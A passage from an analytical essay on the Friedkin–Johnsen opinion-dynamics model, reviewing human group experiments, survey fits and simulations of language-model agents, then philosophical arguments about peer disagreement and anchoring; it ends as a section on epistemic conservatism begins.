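Friedkin and colleagues designed the long series of dilemmas to study how self-weight changes. They hypothesized that people who have influenced a group's conclusions become more confident on the next issue, while those who have not influenced them become more accommodating. The exact form of the hypothesis is that a person's self-weight on one issue equals their influence centrality on the previous one. If everybody influences everybody else, at least indirectly, repeating this over many issues usually concentrates all influence in one person, whose initial opinion the others adopt.

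As hypothesized, people with more past influence gave themselves more weight on the next issue, and the effect of their average influence over all earlier issues grew as the series went on. According to the fitted equation, two people with average influence centralities of 0.1 and 0.4 would differ in self-weight by about 0.15 after the first issue and about 0.52 after the fourteenth. More people also kept all 100 units for themselves in later discussions. Expected discussion time fell from about 15 minutes to about 11 over the series, but the likelihood that groups would agree did not change.

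The exact form of the hypothesis does not fit the data. The four influence centralities in a group must add up to 1, so they average 0.25, while self-weights averaged 0.64. People who had been influential became firmer relative to the others, but everyone was much firmer than the equation predicts. No group had time to reach the predicted end state. Average influence within groups levelled off at unequal values, well short of one person having all of it.

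### Problems with correct answers

A choice dilemma has no correct answer, and a person's reply partly reflects their taste for risk. *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences* (Friedkin and Bullo, 2017) examines questions that do have a correct answer. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on when groups reach the truth and when they abandon it. Friedkin and Bullo conclude that the model "substantially clarifies how truth wins in groups". In UC Santa Barbara's account of the work, Friedkin describes the problem as the "substantial hazard rate of groups adopting false positions" even when someone could explain how to find the true answer.

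Suppose a jacket costs £100, and its price falls by 20 per cent and then rises by 20 per cent. A hasty person says it costs £100 again, while a careful one says £96. If both have anchors and listen to each other, the model moves them to two answers in between, such as £97 and £99, although no argument supports either. They would agree on £96 only if the hasty person had no anchor.

In a real conversation, the careful person can point out that a fifth of £80 is £16, and the hasty one may then drop the first answer entirely. The model can record this afterwards as a self-weight of zero, but it does not include the argument that caused the change, so it would give the same result if a confident person had talked the group into £100. The equation for self-weight also ignores accuracy, so being influential on the last problem raises a person's confidence by the same amount whether they were right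 or wrong.

### Surveys about values

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values roughly every five years, so it can be used to test models over much longer periods than laboratory discussions, which last minutes. Devia and Giordano (2023), in *Classification-Based Opinion Formation Model Embedding Agents' Psychological Traits*, used the survey to compare opinion models, including the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models and one of their own. They based the initial opinions of 100 simulated people on the answers to 30 questions in 26 countries from the 2005–2009 wave, let these people influence one another, and compared the resulting distribution with the answers from 2010–2014. They counted a prediction as accurate if its total error was smaller than the error from misplacing 35 of the 100 people by one step on the ten-point scale.

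Assuming that nobody changed their mind gave accurate predictions for 43 per cent of the 780 combinations of country and question. Devia and Giordano's own model, in which people may conform, keep their opinion or become more extreme, reached 97 per cent, but they had chosen each population's traits separately for every question by searching for values that reproduced the later answers. When a country's traits had to be the same for all questions, accuracy fell to 28 per cent, which is worse than assuming no change.

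The Friedkin–Johnsen model would be as easy to fit in this way. If every susceptibility is 0, it predicts no change. If someone has no attachment to their initial opinion and copies one person whose opinion never changes, they end up with that person's opinion. A researcher who can choose all the weights can therefore turn almost any starting distribution into almost any other within the same range. The model does keep opinions within their initial range, but survey answers usually cover the whole scale from the start, so this limit excludes very little. A close fit under these conditions is weak evidence for any mechanism.

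The survey also interviews different people each time. Devia and Giordano treat successive waves as answers from the same people, "which is not the case in reality", as they explain in the supplement to *A framework to analyze opinion formation models*. A stable national distribution could therefore hide many individual changes that cancel out. The surveys do show that plain averaging is wrong for whole countries. In Devia and Giordano's simulations, the DeGroot model reached consensus within a few rounds, which they describe as a strong bias absent from real life. Anchors would remove the bias, but so would many other assumptions, including that most people in a country never talk to each other.

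### Language models with an assigned opinion

Researchers can observe every round of a discussion between language models, repeat it, and control who reads what. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents, each a separate instance of a language model, discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. They used a fictional person so that the models would have little prior knowledge to draw on. Each agent began with a different assigned stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive, and wrote a short message in every round after reading the others' messages. A program then rated the sentiment of each message as a number.

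He and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen rule to discussions in which each agent's first message stayed in its prompt throughout. In groups whose agents all used the same language model, average susceptibility ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. He and colleagues judged the trajectories "largely consistent" with the rule, except for those of Mistral Large, which fitted worst.

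The fitted anchors are weak. In a pair of agents who listen only to each other, a susceptibility of 0.82 leaves about 10 per cent of the initial gap, and one of 0.98 leaves about 1 per cent. The anchors also changed with the group. In a mixed group with one agent from each of five language models, four agents had susceptibilities of 1 or nearly 1. Only Mistral Large had a noticeable anchor, though it had the weakest one when models were grouped with their own copies. These estimates are better read as describing one conversation than as traits of the language models, because He and colleagues had to estimate 25 independent quantities from about 95 opinions observed in a single discussion.

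### A pull towards a shared view

Agents discussing a real controversy behave differently. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) simulated networks of 30 agents posting about climate change, vaccines or gun control, using Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Each agent received an initial stance between −1 (complete disagreement) and 1 (complete agreement), which its prompt repeated whenever it wrote a post. The researchers then fitted eight versions of the averaging rule to some of the runs and tested them on others.

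The Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicted opinions barely better than the DeGroot rule. Adding a bias term, which pulls all agents of the same language model towards a single opinion on a given topic, reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88 per cent. The reduction was at least 81 per cent on every topic for Llama 3.1 and between 56 and 66 per cent for Qwen3. The term made the prediction slightly worse only for Gemma 3 on climate change.

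With the bias term, an agent's next opinion has four ingredients, whose weights add up to 1. These are three of the nine fitted cases:

| Language model and topic | Own current opinion | Neighbours' opinions | Initial opinion | Shared opinion | Position of shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, gun control | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3, vaccines | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
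| Gemma 3, gun control | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.40 |

The weight on the initial opinion never exceeded 0.04. Its long-run effect is slightly larger than this weight suggests, because the weight on an agent's own current opinion mainly affects how fast the agent's view changes. For Llama 3.1 on gun control, the initial opinion eventually makes up about 12 per cent of an agent's view, and the shared opinion makes up nearly all the rest. In a group that is neutral on average, an agent assigned complete disagreement would settle at about 0.64, well on the side of agreement.

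This is mathematically close to Taylor's 1968 model with one broadcaster that everybody hears. The agents have something like an anchor, but it lies outside the discussion and is the same for all of them, so it draws them together. Probine and colleagues suggest that training may have given the language models consistent views on such topics. They also warn that the bias term may absorb effects of the prompts and of the way they converted posts into numbers. An effect of training could explain the contrast with He and colleagues' results, since language models have not learned any views about the fictional Noah.

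An experiment by Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), reported in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, supports the same conclusion, though for a different reason from the one they stress. They placed up to 10 agents with a fixed extreme opinion of +2 among 50 agents running on Llama 3.2, while the others started at −1, 0 or 1. With 10 extremists, the others moved by 1.5 to 1.9 points on average, compared with about 0.5 in a Friedkin–Johnsen simulation. But the researchers had assumed an anchor weight of 0.5 in the simulation, and a smaller weight would have allowed a larger shift. Their prompts also reminded agents only of their previous opinion, not their first.

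The runs without extremists are harder to reconcile with the rule, because opinions still rose by 0.66 to 0.78 points on three of four topics. When identical agents give equal weight to one another, averaging does not change their mean opinion, whatever anchor weight they share. Something other than averaging must have raised the opinions, and the obvious candidate is a view built into the language model.

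### Hidden anchors

In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) modelled each agent as having its own anchor and estimated where that anchor was. Three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, choosing from 42 possibilities. Each agent gave its five most likely diagnoses with probabilities, then revised them five times after reading one neighbour's answer. They ran each of the 10 cases three times with each of three language models, for a total of 90 runs.

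In many runs, the probability of the correct diagnosis rose above the highest value any agent had given at the start. In a COVID case run on Llama-3.1-70B, the agents began with nearly identical answers, and the probability rose from about 0.60 to 0.93, whereas the standard rule would have kept it near 0.60.

The frequency of such escapes depends on the threshold used. In about three quarters of the runs for each language model, an opinion rises more than 0.02 above the initial range. With a threshold of 0.10, the share is 77 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, 23 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. The count includes temporary rises by a single agent.

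To explain the escapes, Pokharel and Dantu replace the initial opinion in the rule with an unknown opinion bᵢ. For an agent i that reads one neighbour j,

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − α − βᵢ)xᵢ(t) + αxⱼ(t) + βᵢbᵢ

Here α is the weight on the neighbour and βᵢ is the weight on the hidden anchor bᵢ. If bᵢ equals the initial opinion, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. Otherwise, opinions can leave the initial range and move towards the range of the hidden anchors.

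Adding unknowns to a rule never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate them. Pokharel and Dantu therefore estimated the unknowns from two repetitions of a case and predicted the changes in the third. The table gives the average R² of these predictions. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average change, and a negative value is worse than that.

| Language model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
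|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

Including a hidden anchor clearly improves predictions for Llama, makes little difference for Qwen and worsens predictions for gpt-oss. Pokharel and Dantu attribute this difference to where the anchors lie. The estimated weight on the anchor was about the same for all three models, between 0.34 and 0.36, but on the correct diagnosis Llama's anchors typically lay 0.33 outside the range of initial opinions, compared with only 0.10 for the other two models. They conclude that gpt-oss is anchored to its own first answer. The table hardly supports that conclusion, because the Friedkin–Johnsen rule predicts gpt-oss no better than the DeGroot rule, which has no anchors, and neither rule predicts it well.

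Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their estimates are weak. Because each run had only five changes, the uncertainty range for an individual agent's anchor weight included zero in 46 per cent of cases for Llama and 87 per cent for gpt-oss. They calculate the anchor's position by dividing another estimate by this weight, so the position is almost arbitrary when the weight is small. They did not look inside the language models for anything corresponding to an anchor, and they describe "internal belief" as an interpretation of bᵢ.

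Other mechanisms could also take opinions out of the initial range. Agents reread the symptoms in every round, so they may be reconsidering the evidence. They may also treat agreement as confirmation. If two independent doctors each have evidence that raises an even chance to 60 per cent, combining their evidence should give about 69 per cent, which is higher than either doctor's estimate. The three agents were copies of one language model looking at the same symptoms, so their agreement deserved much less weight than the doctors' would, but they may have given it as much. A hidden anchor would describe the result of either process without explaining it.

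Leaving the initial range did not make the groups more reliable either. Llama's final average favoured the right disease in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other two. But the departures from that range show that a discussion can produce opinions that no mixture of the starting ones would contain. People who give each other new reasons can presumably reach such opinions too.

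### Anchors and slow changes of mind

All these studies have trouble telling an anchor from a slow change of mind. Suppose two people start 100 points apart and each gives most of the weight to their own current opinion. In one version they also have an anchor weight of 0.1 and a self-weight of 0.9. In the other they have no anchors and a self-weight of about 0.93. The gap between them develops as follows:

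| Round | With anchors | Without anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 82 | 86 |
| 2 | 69 | 75 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 |
| 4 | 53 | 56 |
| 5 | 48 | 48 |
| 20 | 36 | 5 |

After five rounds, the two pairs are equally far apart, and during those rounds each person's opinion differs by no more than about 3 points between the versions. Ordinary noise in a survey answer or a sentiment score would hide a difference that small, even though one pair is moving toward agreement and the other has almost reached its permanent disagreement.

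The human experiments record only the opinions before and after the conversation, not those in each round. The 100 units also do not distinguish between the two kinds of attachment. If a participant keeps 60 of them, those 60 could reflect attachment to the opinion written down at the start or to the one formed during the conversation. Friedkin and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the anchor weight can be derived from the self-weight.

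Even with 20 recorded rounds, attachment to an initial opinion is easy to confuse with slow movement away from it. He et al. write that Llama 3.3 held on to its extremely negative starting position in the mixed group, but they estimate its susceptibility at 1 and its self-weight at 0.69. By those estimates, it had no attachment to its starting position and was only slow to move.

Longer discussions would help test whether the anchors are real, and so would shifting everyone's current opinions halfway through. With language-model agents, an experimenter could do this by editing the transcript they read while leaving their first statements unchanged. Opinions would drift back if the anchors were real, and would otherwise continue from the new position. None of the experiments described here included such a shift. They also used language models far weaker than the strongest of 2026, and Probine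 and colleagues suspect that newer models may give more weight to the current conversation.

The longest laboratory discussion lasted 27 minutes, so these discussions are weak evidence of what people would think about justice or animal suffering after years of reflection. A number between 0 and 100 also leaves out most of what they would be reflecting on.

Even a perfect fit would also not show whether people were right to hold on to their initial opinions as firmly as they did. Suppose two students discussing the choice between a secure job and a risky one each keep 60 units for themselves. One holds on because she knows she sleeps badly when money is uncertain, and the others' tastes for risk don't change that. The other holds on because he got his way on the last three dilemmas and now expects to. The model gives both the same anchor weight, so if they start with the same opinion and talk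 with the same people, it predicts the same final opinion for both.

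## Whether it is reasonable to stay anchored among people who disagree

The student who sleeps badly when money is uncertain seems to have a better reason to hold on to her opinion than the one who is used to getting his way. But an argument in *Rational Consensus in Science and Society* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1981) would count against both of them. Lehrer had already reached its conclusion in 1976. Kelly (2006) summarises that conclusion as the claim that rational disagreement is impossible among people who share the same information and have even minimal respect for one another's judgment. On this view, such people should keep revising their opinions until they agree. Lehrer and Wagner applied the argument to ethics and politics as well as science.

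### Three premises that lead to consensus

The mathematics is the same as in the DeGroot model, but an influence weight now represents how reliable one person thinks another is, relative to the rest of the group. The lecture slides *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014) give the example of three colleagues who disagree about whether a job candidate will get hired. Hannes puts the probability at 0.8, Conor at 0.5 and Stephan at 0.4. Conor thinks the other two are equally reliable and both far more reliable than he is, so he gives each of them a weight of 0.45 and himself 0.1, which moves his estimate to 0.59. The others revise their estimates using their own weights, and then all three repeat the process.

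The slides quote Lehrer's reasons for three premises from which consensus follows mathematically. The first is respect, which means that everybody gives some weight to everybody else, directly or through a chain of people. Lehrer regards this as part of what makes a group a single community of inquiry, since people who give each other no weight belong to separate communities. The second is repetition, which requires people to keep averaging. After one round the colleagues still disagree, and each still thinks the others may be right. Lehrer argues that refusing to average again is the same as giving the others a weight of zero at that point, as if one could not be mistaken, and he calls this "individual dogmatism at some stage". The third is constancy, which requires people to keep the same weights until they learn something new about who is reliable.

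An anchored person accepts respect and constancy but rejects repetition. Ann, for example, started at 60 km/h and had a susceptibility of 1/2. In the first round she moves from 60 to 75, just as someone without an anchor would if she gave 3/4 of the weight to her own current opinion and 1/4 to Ben's. In the second round, that person gives 3/4 of the weight to 75 and reaches 83.3, while Ann again gives half the weight to 60 and reaches only 75.8.

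Lehrer's charge of dogmatism does not quite fit Ann, who gives Ben's current opinion a weight of 1/4 in every round. If Ben learned something that moved him permanently from 109 to 150, she would move from 76 to 90. She stops moving because the pull of Ben's opinion balances the pull of her own first opinion. Lehrer considers only consensus and zero weight because he assumes that people average only current opinions, so his argument does not cover her case. But Ann still needs a reason to keep returning to her first opinion, 60, once she has revised it.

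### Counting an opinion more than once

The natural objection is that Ann's 75 already includes her 60, so she counts the same opinion again each time she goes back to it. Her initial opinion has about 72 per cent of the weight in her equilibrium opinion. Of this, 50 percentage points come directly from the anchor, 18 through her own current opinion, and 4 back through Ben. If all three people had equally good, independent evidence about a single fact, her own opinion would deserve one third of the weight.

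Like all repeated averaging, Lehrer's procedure also counts opinions more than once. It gives Ben's initial opinion 3/7 of the weight in the consensus, although nobody judged that his evidence was better. The premises of repetition and constancy are also hard to reconcile. If the colleagues learn nothing new between rounds, they seem to have little reason to revise their opinions a second time. If they do learn something, such as that a trusted colleague puts great trust in somebody else, they may have reason to change their weights.

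Another example in the slides shows that repetition can be useful. Two detectives investigate a murder with six suspects. Green and Peacock have black hair and wore cotton. Scarlet and Plum have brown hair, but Scarlet wore cotton and Plum wore polyester. Mustard and White have white hair and wore polyester. The killer had black hair and wore cotton, but Detective Farbeo knows only the hair colour and Detective Kleidum only the fabric. At a press conference, each repeatedly announces their own probability that the killer's name begins with P.

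Farbeo says 1/2 and Kleidum says 1/3, and both repeat their answers twice. The fourth time, Kleidum also says 1/2. Farbeo's first answer rules out white hair, because he would have said 0 if the hair had been white. With white hair excluded, polyester would have left Kleidum with only Plum, and her second answer would have been 1. She says 1/3 again, which rules out polyester. Brown hair would then have left Farbeo with only Scarlet, and his third answer would have been 0. He says 1/2 again, so Kleidum can conclude that the hair was black.

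This illustrates a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two people start with the same prior probabilities, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Then their probabilities must be equal. Lasting disagreement between perfect Bayesians about a fact therefore requires different priors or a lack of common knowledge. But the theorem does not support Lehrer's procedure, because Kleidum ignores Farbeo's number for three rounds and then adopts it completely, which no constant weight would produce. A philosopher who thinks reasonable people can start with different priors will reject the theorem's assumption that the priors are the same.

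*Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue* (Lehrer and Wagner, 1983) addresses the separate question of why people should combine opinions by averaging at all. Its argument relies on two conditions. If everyone gives an option a probability of zero, the group must too, and the group's probability for an option may depend only on the members' probabilities for that option. When there are at least three mutually exclusive options that cover every possibility, only weighted averages with fixed weights satisfy both conditions.

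The philosopher Robert Laddaga objected that averaging creates dependence between events that everyone considers independent. Suppose one person gives rain and a train strike a probability of 0.2 each, another gives them 0.8 each, and both consider the two events independent. Their probabilities for both events happening are then 0.04 and 0.64. The averages are 0.5 for each event and 0.34 for both together, although independent events would give 0.25. Lehrer and Wagner reply that a method which also preserved independence would have to adopt one member's probabilities every time, and that in many cases nobody cares about the independence. Their theorem is a good defence of averaging as a way to produce one set of numbers for a group, but it doesn't explain why each member should believe those numbers or why anyone should average more than once.

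### What peers owe each other

Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, in which two epistemic peers disagree. Peers have the same evidence and are equally likely to judge it correctly. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Adam Elga defends a conciliatory position. He argues that you should give a peer's opinion the same weight as your own because, before hearing the peer's answer, you would put your chance of being right in a disagreement at one half. Elga compares listening to an adviser with deferring to your own future opinion. Bob expects to be drunk by midnight, so he has no reason to trust how confident he will be then in his driving. On this view, the weight you should give an opinion depends on the information and condition of the person who holds it, and your own opinion gets no extra weight just because it is yours.

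Thomas Kelly defends the steadfast position. Suppose two people study the same evidence, and one weighs it properly while the other makes a mistake. Kelly argues that the first need not abandon a well-supported conclusion merely because the second disagrees. One objection is that each will think the other made the mistake. Kelly can answer that two people may feel equally sure without being equally justified.

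Neither position supports the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium. If two peers start at 0 and 1, giving both opinions equal weight takes them to 0.5 in one exchange. If the evidence supports 0, then on Kelly's view the first person can stay there and the second has a reason to move all the way to 0. In the model, with a susceptibility of 0.5 and each listening only to the other, they end at 1/3 and 2/3, so each gives their own initial opinion twice the weight of the other's. Two people who regard each other as peers on a single question of fact cannot both justify this weighting.

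People in disputes about values rarely have much reason to regard each other as peers. Elga notes that those who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many connected questions too. This justifies giving an opponent's opinion less weight, but a small influence weight by itself only delays agreement, and trusting others less than oneself doesn't justify staying anchored to one's initial opinion.

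Staying anchored is easier to defend for actions than for beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Laksha, a doctor who finds the arguments for surgery and for medication exactly balanced. She should suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to treat the patient, and delaying is also a choice. Similarly, two scientists might consider their hypotheses equally likely and still each pursue their own, because the field learns more if someone tests both. Someone who saw only which hypothesis each one worked on would think them stubborn.

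Repeated averaging makes more sense for choices that a group has to make together than for facts. Friends choosing a restaurant may average their preferences because they want to accommodate one another. That wish is not evidence, so acting on it twice doesn't count anything twice, and it lasts as long as they still disagree about where to eat.

### When the right answer differs from person to person

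The strongest case for staying anchored is on questions whose right answer differs from person to person. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are now discussing how fast each of them can safely drive a certain road, rather than a speed limit. They have different cars, eyesight and reflexes, so their right answers differ. Each can still learn from the others because the road is the same.

Suppose the right answer varies from driver to driver, with variance τ² around an average μ that nobody knows in advance. Each person's initial opinion uᵢ is their own right answer plus an error with mean zero and variance σ². Suppose also that the errors and the differences between drivers are all independent and normally distributed, and that everyone knows τ² and σ².

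If Ann knew μ, she would have two estimates of her safe speed. Her own opinion would have an error variance of σ², and μ would have one of τ², because she may differ from the average driver. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, so that μ gets the weight

λ = σ²/(σ² + τ²)

and her own opinion gets 1 − λ. Since she does not know μ, she uses the best available estimate of it, the group's average initial opinion ū. The best estimate for person i is therefore

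λū + (1 − λ)uᵢ

This is the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium when everyone has susceptibility λ and gives equal weight to every current opinion, including their own. The group reaches it in one round, because the average opinion is still ū afterward and another round would change nothing.

If σ² and τ² are equal, λ is 1/2, and the three drivers should settle on 78.3, 108.3 and 103.3 km/h. In a large group, estimates formed this way have half the expected squared error that people would have if they all kept their initial opinions or all adopted the average. Although Ann returns to 60 in every round, its total weight in her opinion stays at 2/3, which is the right weight for it as evidence about her own driving. If there were no real differences between people, τ² would be zero, λ would be 1 and the best estimate would be a consensus. λ would be 0 if nobody made errors, and everyone should then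 keep their initial opinion.

The match also holds for people who differ in accuracy. Give each person their own error variance σᵢ² and a susceptibility of σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + τ²), and let everyone still pay equal attention to all current opinions. At equilibrium the group's average opinion is

(the sum of (1 − λⱼ)uⱼ) / (the sum of (1 − λⱼ))

so firmer people have more influence on it. The weight 1 − λⱼ is proportional to 1/(σⱼ² + τ²), which measures how much person j's initial opinion reveals about the average driver. The equilibrium average is thus the best estimate of μ, and each person's final opinion combines it correctly with their own signal. Nobody has to know who else is accurate. People only have to know how far to trust themselves, and several rounds of averaging do the rest.

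This justification is limited because it requires equal attention, which is rare in real networks. When Ann and Cara hear only Ben, the same anchors leave Cara at 109.7 instead of 103.3, because Ann's low figure has little influence on her. The justification also assumes that nobody learns anything new about their own case. If Cara tries the road on a wet day and frightens herself, she should change her anchor. Finally, the formula gives weight to an initial opinion as evidence about the person who holds it, whereas epistemic conservatism would give it weight because the person already holds it.

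Applying the formula to values requires a view about τ². A person's tolerance for financial risk may properly depend on temperament, so the student who loses sleep over money can defend her anchor. The other student's past victories don't justify his anchor in this way. Many people think the fair way to fund schools doesn't depend on who is asking. On that view, τ² is zero, and an administrator with an anchor is giving too much weight to one fallible opinion.

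### An anchor made by forgetting

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) also derives the Friedkin–Johnsen rule from Bayesian updating, but by a different route. Its agents discuss a single yes-or-no question, and a program outside the language model stores each agent's belief as a probability. An agent starts as if it had already made κ observations, divided between yes and no according to its initial opinion. Each remark it hears counts as one more observation, divided according to how strongly the remark supports each side.

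Without forgetting, the initial opinion has a weight of κ/(κ + t) after t remarks. If κ is 4, this is 50 per cent after four remarks and about 4 per cent after a hundred. The weight approaches zero, so agents who keep talking eventually agree, however stubborn they are at the start. Akbar and colleagues therefore reduce the accumulated weight of earlier remarks by 30 per cent with each new remark, while the initial opinion keeps its full weight. The total weight of the remarks then never exceeds that of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, observations, so an agent with a κ of 4 permanently gives its initial opinion about 55 per cent of the weight.

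Groups of 20 agents showed the predicted pattern when they argued about railways and roads in a fictional town. With forgetting, their final beliefs came close to the Friedkin–Johnsen equilibrium (R² between 0.93 and 0.99 for four language models). Without forgetting, disagreement nearly vanished in a test with one of these models. The researchers had programmed the updating rule, so these results show that the agents could convey their beliefs in words. They are not evidence about how language models or people naturally revise their opinions.

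The derivation is a weak justification for anchoring because it exempts the initial opinion from forgetting. If old evidence deserves less weight because the world changes, the oldest evidence should fade most. Fading is easier to defend as a correction for double counting. Nineteen agents who keep repeating themselves do not supply new evidence with every remark, so a listener is right to limit the remarks' combined weight. But that limit should depend on how much independent evidence the group has. Akbar and colleagues instead chose the rate of forgetting after trial runs showed which rates sustained disagreement. They also made the right answer the same for every agent, so their agents disagree at the end only because of how they remember.

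### The cost of holding out

People may also hold on to an opinion because they dislike giving it up. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, showed that averaging with an anchor is what people would do if they disliked both departing from their internal opinion and disagreeing with their neighbours. If person i's internal opinion is sᵢ and their expressed opinion is zᵢ, their cost is

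(zᵢ − sᵢ)² + the sum over neighbours j of wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)²

Here the weights wᵢⱼ need not sum to 1. When the neighbours' opinions are held fixed, this cost is lowest at the weighted average that the restricted Friedkin–Johnsen rule gives. The rule's equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can reduce their own cost by changing only their own opinion.

The equilibrium usually does not minimize the total cost. Suppose two people have internal opinions of 0 and 1 and a mutual weight of 1. Their equilibrium opinions are 1/3 and 2/3, so each is 1/3 away from their own internal opinion and 1/3 away from the other person. Adding the squares of these distances gives each a cost of 2/9, for a total of 4/9. The lowest possible total is 2/5, at opinions of 2/5 and 3/5. People compromise too little because each ignores the discomfort their firmness causes the other. Full agreement at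 1/2 would be worse than either, with a total of 1/2, because both would have given up too much.

Bindel and colleagues prove that when influence is mutual, the equilibrium never costs more than 9/8 of the minimum. They do it by splitting the internal opinions into independent patterns of disagreement across the network. Each pattern has a number m that measures how strongly the ties pull against it, and for that pattern the ratio of equilibrium cost to minimum cost is

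(m + 2)(2m + 1) / (2(m + 1)²)

The ratio is close to 1 when ties are very weak, because people hardly affect one another, and when ties are very strong, because people nearly agree anyway. It peaks at 9/8 when m is 1. Three people in a line with internal opinions of 0, 1/2 and 1 reach this maximum, with a cost of 3/8 at equilibrium and a minimum of 1/3. The bound of 9/8 still holds if people differ in how much they care about their internal opinions or if some never change what they say.

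The bound no longer holds when influence is one-sided. Suppose 100 people with an internal opinion of 0 all follow a celebrity who has an internal opinion of 1 and listens to nobody. The followers end at 1/2 and their costs add up to 50, although the total would be at most 1 if the celebrity said 0. If the celebrity listened to just one follower, with a weight of 1, the celebrity would move to 2/3 and the followers to 1/3, and the total would fall to about 22.

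The bound also depends on a continuous scale and squared distances. In *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013), people can choose only from a fixed set of opinions. A whole group can then be stuck saying yes while every member privately believes no, because anyone who switched alone would disagree with all the others. If they all said no, nobody would disagree with the others or with their own belief, so the ratio has no upper limit. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Compromise in Opinion Formation* (Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2021) assumes that people care only about their largest distance from their own belief or from any neighbour's opinion, and that their neighbours are the people whose opinions are closest to that belief. With one neighbour each, the sum of these largest distances at the worst equilibrium can be three times the minimum, and the ratio grows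 roughly in proportion to the number of neighbours.

The game makes anchoring rational for people with these particular dislikes, and the 9/8 bound means that they do each other little harm by it as long as influence is mutual. But the total cost doesn't measure whether anyone's opinion is correct. Two people with internal opinions of 0 and 1 have the same costs whether the right answer is 0, 1 or 7. The anchor may not even concern belief, since on this reading someone can keep the same private opinion throughout and only adjust what they say to others.

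### Accuracy when there is one right answer

On a question of fact, where the right answer is the same for everyone, anchors can make a group more accurate by limiting how much the errors of a few influential people affect it. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives the formula. Suppose initial opinions are independent and correct on average, with error variance σᵢ² for person i. The group's average final opinion is then also correct on average, and its error variance is the sum of yᵢ²σᵢ², where yᵢ is person i's influence centrality. If everyone is equally accurate, this sum is smallest when everyone has equal influence. Otherwise, it is smallest when each person's influence is proportional to 1/σᵢ².

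When everyone in a large group pays equal attention to everyone, members already have equal influence, so anchors do not make the average opinion more accurate and only keep members away from it. With a susceptibility of 0.5, each person's error variance falls to about a quarter of its initial value, whereas without anchors it would fall almost to zero.

A large star network gives a different result. Everyone else listens only to one central person, who listens equally to all of them. Suppose all are equally accurate at the start and have the same susceptibility λ. The others' initial errors cancel in their average, but the central person's initial error, e, does not. At equilibrium the central person's error is e/(1 + λ), and the average error of the others is λe/(1 + λ). Each of the others also keeps a share 1 − λ of their own initial error. With λ = 0.5, the group's average is off by e/3,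 so its error variance is 1/9 of one person's initial variance. A typical member's error variance is 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36, of that initial variance.

| Susceptibility | Error variance of the group's average | Error variance of a typical member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Close to 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the group is near consensus, everyone shares half of the central person's error. Stronger anchors make the group's average more accurate, but past a point they make individual members less accurate. An outsider who averages the group's opinions therefore benefits from strong anchors, while the members do best with an anchor weight of about 0.13. Even that weight only compensates for a network that gives one person too much influence. Someone who averaged all the initial opinions would have almost no error.

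It also matters who stays anchored. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2024), in *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds*, simulated Friedkin–Johnsen discussions on a Twitter network, using real users' opinions about the war in Ukraine. They treated the average initial opinion as the truth and measured users' mean squared distance from it. By changing only how stubborn 50 chosen users were, they could raise this error by 208 per cent or cut it by 51 per cent.

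In the star network, the central person's anchor strongly affects everyone else's accuracy. If everyone else keeps a susceptibility of 0.5 but the central person never moves, a typical member's error variance rises from 0.36 to 0.50. If the central person has no anchor, it falls to 0.25, because that person then passes on the average of everyone else's opinion without adding any error. If everyone else's susceptibility is also raised to 0.9, it falls to 0.01. On a question with one right answer, the person everybody listens to therefore has the weakest justification for staying anchored.

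## Whether epistemic conservatism is attachment to a starting view

Ann's first opinion about her safe speed deserves lasting weight because it is evidence about her own eyesight, reflexes and car. Epistemic conservatives go further and hold that a person has some reason to keep a view simply because she already holds it, although other reasons can outweigh this one. If they are right, attachment to an initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model might be reasonable even when that opinion is not evidence of anything.

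### What conservatives defend

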